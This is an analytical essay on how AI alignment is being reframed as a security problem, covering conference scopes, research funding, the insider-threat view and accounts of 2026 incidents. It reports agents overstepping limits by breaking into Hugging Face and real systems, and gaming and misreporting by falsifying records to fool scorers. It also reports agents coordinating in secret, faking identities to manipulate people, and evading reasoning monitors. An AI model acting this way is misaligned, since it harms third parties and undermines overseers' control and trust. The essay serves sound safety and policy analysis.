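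Fairness and ethics researchers have been more open to security work than security researchers have been to theirs. For its 2027 conference, FAccT lists "AI red teaming and adversarial testing", "Threat models and mitigations" and "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" beside its traditional subjects. It excludes work without a deep interest in the social side of computing, and work on "purely hypothetical concerns". The first rule would exclude a purely mathematical security paper, even if it included the attacker that the organisers of USENIX Security ask for. The second could exclude research on how a future model might escape human control, depending on how much evidence the reviewers wanted.

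General machine-learning conferences don't have to decide whether bias and ethics belong in AI security. ICLR, one of the largest, groups "fairness, safety, privacy" under societal considerations, in a list of topics that ranges from robotics to learning theory.

| Conference | Heading closest to fairness | Audit of a hiring gap with no attacker | Attack that plants a hiring gap |
|---|---|---|---|
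| SaTML 2026 | Fairness and interpretability | In scope | In scope |
| USENIX Security 2027 | None | Out of scope | In scope |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 | Security for at-risk populations | Probably out of scope | In scope |
| FAccT 2027 | Algorithmic fairness and bias | In scope | In scope if it deals with the social side |
| ICLR 2027 | Societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy | In scope | In scope |

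These judgements are based on the wording of the calls, and reviewers may be more or less generous in practice. Both security conferences state that their topic lists are not exhaustive.

The security conferences have good reasons for their rules. Their reviewers know how to judge an attack, but may not know whether a statistical test for discrimination is sound, or whether employment law would allow the proposed fix. Reviewers also have a lot to read. USENIX Security now limits each author to seven submissions per cycle, which suggests that some people were sending more. Fairness researchers can also publish elsewhere if a paper is rejected as out of scope.

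Where a paper is published affects who reads it. Somebody who follows only the security conferences will see bias mainly as something an attacker causes. The conferences' rules also give security researchers interested in fairness a reason to include an attacker in their work. This may partly explain why research on fairness poisoning describes many carefully designed attackers but no known real ones, although those papers have also appeared outside security conferences.

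Roytburg and Miller would like conferences to create joint safety and ethics tracks, with reviewers from both fields and papers co-written by technical and social scientists. They also suggest shared benchmarks that require a model both to resist jailbreaks and to treat groups equally. They published their study with a conference founded to unite the two fields, and they point out that even its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks.

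### Where the money went

Roytburg and Miller also blame separate funding sources for the divide, but they didn't measure the funding. People often describe the changes since 2023 as money moving from fairness to safety and then to security. In a few cases, a funder has said openly that it was changing its priorities. In others, one programme ended and another began around the same time, and there is little other evidence of a link.

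#### The United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, used to have a programme specifically for fairness in AI. In March 2019 the NSF and Amazon each promised it up to $10 million over three years. Amazon helped pay for the grants but did not select them. The programme's last call for proposals came out in 2021. In 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI, in a new partnership with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks.

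The fairness programme was planned to last three years, and the NSF did not present the safety programme as its successor. The dates alone are therefore poor evidence that safety replaced fairness or was funded at its expense.

The 2025 grant cancellations are different because the NSF gave its reasons. On 18 April it said it was ending grants that did not match its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It cancelled more than 1,000 within a few weeks. This was a deliberate move away from subjects close to fairness research, and a researcher planning to study racial bias in hiring software would have had good reason to worry about how to describe the project.

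It is harder to say how much research on AI bias was lost. Many of the cancelled grants were for science education, and the total doesn't separate studies of biased software from schemes to recruit more women into engineering. Most grants from the fairness programme were probably near their end by then. Some researchers also had their funding restored. In June 2025, for instance, a federal judge ordered the NSF and other agencies to reinstate grants to researchers at the University of California.

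#### Private donors

Philanthropies fund different kinds of AI work. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. That October, ten foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative meant to give ordinary people more influence over how AI develops.

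These sums don't establish which field has more money. The $40 million was for one round of grants from a funder that makes many others, and the $500 million covers education, the arts and democracy as well as any fairness research. But the sums do make it hard to argue that donors will pay only for work on catastrophe. A bigger problem for fairness researchers may be that a foundation interested in democracy or workers' rights has no particular reason to fund a study with 2,000 prompts and a statistical test.

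#### Britain

The clearest British case of redirection is the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, who had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit five months earlier, wrote to the Turing Institute asking it to put defence and national security first. He also indicated that the government might review its long-term funding, worth £100 million over five years. The institute's dependence on that money would make his request difficult to ignore.

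Even so, Kyle's letter doesn't explain every project the Turing Institute has closed. The institute had begun to cut jobs and projects before he wrote, and defence was already one of its three main priorities, alongside health and the environment. To show that the letter cost fairness research a particular sum, somebody would need to compare the institute's plans from before and after July 2025.

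Britain's programmes for fairness and alignment differ even more in size. The Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000. The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control, started with £15 million, more than 37 times as much. But that money came from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon, Anthropic and several charities, so the British government could not have spent all of it on bias. Nor did Kyle close the challenge to pay for alignment, since its four winners had been chosen in May 2024, before the election that brought him into government.

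But the dates weaken Kyle's claim that his department was already dealing with bias. The challenge he gave as an example in February 2025 had picked its winners nine months earlier. In July 2025, the new money went to alignment, which had long been a safety subject, through an institute that now had "Security" in its name.

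## Alignment problems treated as security problems

The AI Security Institute (AISI) dropped bias in 2025 but kept alignment, although neither necessarily involves an attacker. Developers and governments have started to treat misaligned models much as a company treats an employee it isn't sure it can trust, and in 2026 they had several real incidents to apply this approach to.

### The model as an insider

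Security teams use "insider threat" for someone who has legitimate access to an organisation's systems and might misuse it, such as an employee who copies customer records before joining a rival. An AI agent that writes a company's software or runs its experiments has similar access. Treating the agent as an insider threat means planning for the possibility that it will act against the company, even without evidence that it will.

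An alignment researcher usually wants to know how a model is inclined to behave and how training made it that way. A security team assumes the worst about the model's inclinations and works out how much damage it could do. Similarly, a bank can require two signatures on every large transfer without suspecting either employee who signs.

Assuming the worst makes more sense when many copies of a model are running at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its test environment, and that 1,200 agents try independently:

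chance of at least one escape = 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The average agent is still very well behaved. But if the agents can communicate, the first one to escape can tell the others how it did it.

The main remedies are containment and incident response. Containment limits what a model can reach, for example by keeping it off the internet and giving it few permissions. If containment fails, incident responders stop the system, preserve the records, warn the people affected and fix the weakness. Researchers are also increasingly studying how to get useful work out of models that their developers don't trust.

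Security fixes don't require anyone to know why the model misbehaved. This is an advantage because an explanation can take months and turn out to be wrong, while an engineer can disconnect a server in minutes. The drawback is that a company may think its work is done once it has fixed the vulnerability.

### The security mindset and an objection to it

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security mindset" in 2008 with a story about an ant farm. Instead of ants, the box contained a card that the buyer could send to the manufacturer with an address to have ants posted there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

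Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, developed the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and adding a defence against each one. Someone who worries that thieves will steal a website's password file might encrypt the file and guard it closely. Someone with a security mindset would ask why the site keeps the passwords at all. It could store a scrambled version of each one, which is enough to check a login but very hard to turn back into the password. The site's safety would then no longer depend on guarding the file perfectly. Yudkowsky wants the argument that a system is safe to be short and to rest on as few assumptions as possible.

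He thinks advanced AI needs this approach because a capable system searches through a huge number of possible actions and may find a flaw in its instructions or safeguards, even if it has no ill will towards anybody. A flaw that ordinary use would almost never expose is therefore still dangerous, as it would be if a skilled attacker were looking for it.

Yudkowsky argues mainly for building a different kind of system, and only secondarily for better containment. He has argued elsewhere that developers should never create something that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. By his standard, a lot of containment is "ordinary paranoia".

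Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2023 that computer security is a poor model for alignment because security, unlike most fields, involves an intelligent opponent from the start. Security teams don't control their attackers, but AI developers create the model they are worried about. They choose its data and rewards, and they can test thousands of copies and retrain it if they don't like the results. An adversary would appear only if training went badly, and the obvious response then is to improve the training.

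The objection is clearly right in one respect, because training can change a model's behavior broadly, as the experiments with insecure code showed. Developers therefore have far more control over a model than a bank has over a burglar. But the change in those experiments was a surprise, which shows that developers don't always know what they are teaching a model. Training is also a search for whatever earns a reward, so it can find a mistake in the grading much as an attacker would.

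### One break-in, several descriptions

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a practice program and bring back a hidden code called a flag. Some of the exercises were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

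#### An intrusion

American state officials first described the incident as they would an ordinary computer crime. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote of a "multi-day hacking intrusion". The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls it a "massive" data breach and attributes it to a "complete lack of oversight".

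An OpenAI technical report has separate chapters on lessons for security and for alignment. In the security chapter, OpenAI advises organisations to use several independent controls, since any one could fail, and to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. The advice would be the same if a criminal gang had been running the agents.

OpenAI's timeline is a good argument for the insider-threat view. In May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages. On 26 June, agents in an earlier run of the same exercises took administrator control of an internal software server. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity the next day, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and within days the agents had broken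 into Hugging Face. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

If a human contractor had seized control of a server in June, OpenAI would presumably have stopped him before working out what he wanted. Its staff seem to have treated the incident as a test behaving oddly, but they would have done better to treat it as an intrusion.

#### An alignment failure

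OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour. METR evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the written reasoning of about 1,300 agent runs. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their work, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

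The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the practice server. They also put a lot of effort into falsifying records of what they had done, as an insider covering his tracks might, but their reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

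The attack was probably unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without completing the exercises. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company, largely to learn how to get past this check, but OpenAI had not set one up.

This matters for predicting the next incident. A data thief will target systems that hold data, whereas an agent trying to satisfy a scorer could cause trouble in any task it can't complete honestly. OpenAI's figures support the explanation that the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer. The 198 exercises that no model had ever solved were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar conduct in training. One agent that had to recreate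 a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to access the original, copied it, and got a positive reward.

A better firewall would not have changed what that agent learned. OpenAI can remove impossible exercises and stop rewarding shortcuts, although it says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. This case therefore supports Pope's view of where the problem came from, and Yudkowsky's view of how easily a search can find flaws nobody noticed.

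The independent evidence does not establish what caused the behaviour, because OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI planned to improve them. OpenAI could also redact confidential details. Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their conclusions, but they admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls. METR had already called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find the motives behind them and how training and deployment created those motives.

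#### A failure of care

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments. This is an accusation of negligence in the everyday sense, but his legal claims rest on a state law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the whole community shares. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

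On this view, the agents' motives matter little to whether OpenAI is legally responsible. Bonta does use evidence about alignment, but to challenge OpenAI's promises about safety, which look worse if the company knew how its models behaved. In his complaint, quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI built models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

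According to Xinhua, Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has ruled on these claims. The penalties he wants, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. Court orders to change its practices and give up profits could matter much more.

#### A gap in the rules

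After the break-in, Chi Onwurah wrote to Britain's minister for AI to ask whether companies have to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The government's best-known response comes closer to treating the incident as an intrusion. Rough recounts that the government announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", which *Computer Weekly* likened to first responders for cyber-attacks. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced them by October 2026.

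| Description | Main question | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | How did the agents get in, and what did they take? | Containment and incident response |
| Alignment failure | Why did they do it? | Better tasks, rewards and training |
| Failure of care | What did OpenAI know, and what did it do about it? | Penalties and court orders |
| Gap in the rules | Who must report, and to whom? | Legislation |

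All four descriptions can be true, and a sensible response would use all four remedies. But the easiest remedy may displace the others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### The British institute's own incident

AISI had its own incident in the same month. It was testing how well models could carry out cyber-attacks, and AISI's *Incident Report* says that it deliberately gave them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

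AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into open-source software. Agents also created fake online identities to manipulate people. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI knew of no real-world harm but called the episode "a serious security incident".

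The first explanations were mostly about the test. AISI had mistakenly given the models tasks with no apparent solution, and its staff had not thought they needed to tell the models to avoid manipulating people, Cyber Daily reports. The institute was also unsure whether the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. In its first statement, Anthropic said a broader conversation was needed on how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

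By October, both organisations were putting more of the blame on the model. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. So neither a mistaken belief that the target was fictional nor ignorance of the harm explains its behaviour well.

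Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's replay shows that the model did something it could recognise as harmful, but that result doesn't require this stronger judgement about the model's character. The word "dishonesty" fits the fake identities particularly well. AISI had run the test and left the internet connected, so it had some reason to prefer an explanation that concerned the model. Anthropic had the opposite incentive, which makes its harsh verdict more believable.

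AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or just better at recognising a test. A security team could contain them in either case, but a company deciding whether to release them needs to know which it is.

#### Four more incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during its own hacking exercises. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, the company described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that description, saying it should not have relied on Claude's writing to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

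The fuller analysis found two faults, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but kept concluding that it wasn't. When the researchers edited the record to make this evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

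A security team could log both cases as unauthorised access by an agent and recommend disconnecting the internet. But the reasons for a model's behaviour matter to anyone who plans to use it again. A clear statement of what was off limits would probably have improved Opus 4.7's behaviour a lot, but might have made little difference to Mythos 5's.

Some of Anthropic's other findings favour the security approach. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. This is a good reason to have defences that don't depend on understanding a model's mind. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. It still calls secure infrastructure only one layer of defence,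 and writes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already presented alignment and security work as a joint response.

### When a government calls something a threat

So far, "security" has meant a set of engineering habits. Governments also use the word to justify what they do. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde present a theory of how issues become matters of security, a process they call securitisation, and of the consequences.

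Securitisation starts when someone with authority declares that something valuable, such as the nation or its economy, faces a threat to its survival. The speaker then asks an audience to accept measures that would normally break the rules. For instance, a government might call migration a threat to the nation and ask parliament to allow detention without trial. Buzan and colleagues call this attempt a securitising move, and the issue is securitised only if the audience agrees.

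Under the theory, a government can securitise a real danger or an imaginary one. Buzan and colleagues generally prefer ordinary politics, because emergencies cut debate short, but they accept that some threats justify exceptional measures.

Securitisation theory suggests that labelling AI a security issue should bring urgency and money, along with more secrecy, more discretion for ministers and officials, and fewer people with a say. Renaming AISI was at most a securitising move, since Kyle broke no rules when he changed its name and remit. The wider evidence since then supports some of these predictions much better than others.

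#### Urgency and money

AISI says funding for its Alignment Project had grown from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026, and that the project had chosen its first 60 projects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruiting skilled people into government for less than they could earn in industry.

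It is harder to attribute the funding to the word "security". The institute was already well funded when the government still talked about safety, and some of the Alignment Project's money comes from outside government. The new name may have protected the budget from a government less interested in safety, but there is no direct evidence of that. Labour has also not passed the law it promised, despite the urgency.

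#### Secrecy

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public. Wijk and colleagues' report also has many redactions, but they usually say these protect OpenAI's intellectual property, which a company would want to protect whether it classed the problem as safety or security.

Security work also has a tradition of disclosing failures so that others know what to fix. AISI reported its own incident within about a week of noticing it. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis. Few companies have published anything as detailed about a biased hiring model.

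#### Executive discretion

The prediction about discretion is better supported. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a *Politico* report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute regained access after 17 days. It has no legal power to demand a model, so an informal request was enough to interrupt its main work.

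The episode also shows the limits of what AISI gained from its new identity. It has skilled staff and usually has better access than university researchers, but it doesn't have authority. Putting "Security" in its name may even have made its work look more like something allies should guard from each other, though this is speculation.

#### Fewer voices

After the attack on Hugging Face, more people and organisations commented on OpenAI's safety, including several attorneys general, a parliamentary committee and two independent research organisations. This is ordinary politics and law, and it counts against the theory.

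Most of them, however, asked about control. They wanted to know how the agents escaped, who knew, and who should have stopped them. These are the right questions about an attack that nobody wanted, but they don't address what people should be allowed to do with a model that works perfectly. That question became the subject of a much angrier dispute.

### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic wanted assurances from the US government that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label people usually associate with suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for spying or sabotage. Anthropic is an American company, and the dispute began over its limits on how a customer could use its product.

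The courts have disagreed. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

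#### The ability to influence a model

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. There is a serious case for this. An army that relies on a model depends on something its supplier can change and nobody can fully inspect. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a particular cue appears. If the supplier has also publicly objected to some of the army's plans, a cautious officer might worry that the model will refuse an order at a bad moment. On the insider-threat view, Anthropic's ability to cause such a refusal is reason enough for concern, even without evidence that it would.

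Every developer can influence its models. A company that couldn't would have no way to correct the recklessness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. If that ability alone is a threat, the Pentagon should be equally worried about every company that sells it a model.

Anthropic stood out because it had stated limits. Defenders of the designation can argue, probably correctly, that ability combined with open reluctance is riskier than ability alone. But that risk comes from a disagreement about use, which the government could resolve by buying from another supplier. The disagreement also makes the California court's finding important. A company that expects to be designated for stating its objections has a good reason not to state them, which would leave the military knowing less about its suppliers.

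Worst-case reasoning also works differently on a company than on a model. Most people would think OpenAI could shut down the model that led the Hugging Face attack without wronging it. But a company has legal rights, including the right to criticise the government. It also can't prove that it will never commit sabotage, so if the possibility alone is enough to justify acting against it, good conduct can't protect it.

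#### Who should set the limits

Voters don't choose Anthropic's executives, and an elected government has a strong claim to decide how to defend the country, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic should have had its way. But other people also have a stake in whether a machine may choose whom to kill and whether the state may use AI to watch its own citizens. Legislators could debate both questions in public, but with the designation, the government treated them as a question about whether a supplier was reliable.

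The developer wanted limits, the user wanted none, and society had not been directly consulted. Treating the developer's influence as a threat settles the conflict in the user's favour.

### Military use as a security risk

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute starts from the same weaknesses as the Pentagon but reaches a different conclusion. In a statement on AISI's change of name in February 2025, she argued that using frontier models in defence work could itself endanger national security, because attackers can exploit the models' vulnerabilities and might be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate these risks with the defence ministry's laboratory, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to the systems being approved before they were ready.

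One reply is that armed forces already use imperfect software, and that refusing to use AI is also risky if rivals adopt it. Whether a model makes things worse depends on what it replaces and what it does, as summarising maintenance records is very different from choosing targets. Khlaaf answers that these models' weaknesses can't easily be fixed, so the military can't simply deploy them and repair them later, as it might with other software.

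The incidents of 2026 give her some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have some of the world's best experts on these models, yet all three let agents do unintended things in tests. An army at war might not do better. But those agents were running without their usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. That figure comes from OpenAI's own test, however, and a military customer might have reasons to remove safeguards.

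Khlaaf also wants evaluation to be independent of partnerships with industry. AISI can't easily provide that while it depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. An evaluator that publishes a damning report may wait longer for access to the next model. A law requiring companies to hand over their models would solve much of this problem, but the security label has not yet led to that kind of authority.

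### The harms that security testing accepts

AISI still studies how models behave, not only how to contain them. It has tested Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated scenarios to see whether they would misbehave when they had the chance. AISI says the purpose of such work is to ensure that systems "behave as intended". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's methods and applies them to four frontier models.

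But "as intended" doesn't specify whose intentions count. This hardly mattered in the July attacks, because no developer, user or member of the public wanted agents to break into Hugging Face, but it matters a great deal when the person in charge of the model wants the harm. An employer who tells a hiring model to reject older applicants has no insider threat, because the model stays within its permissions, follows its instructions and attacks nobody. The same would be true of a model that carried out mass surveillance exactly as ordered, and the better its developer had secured it, the harder it would be for anyone else to interfere.
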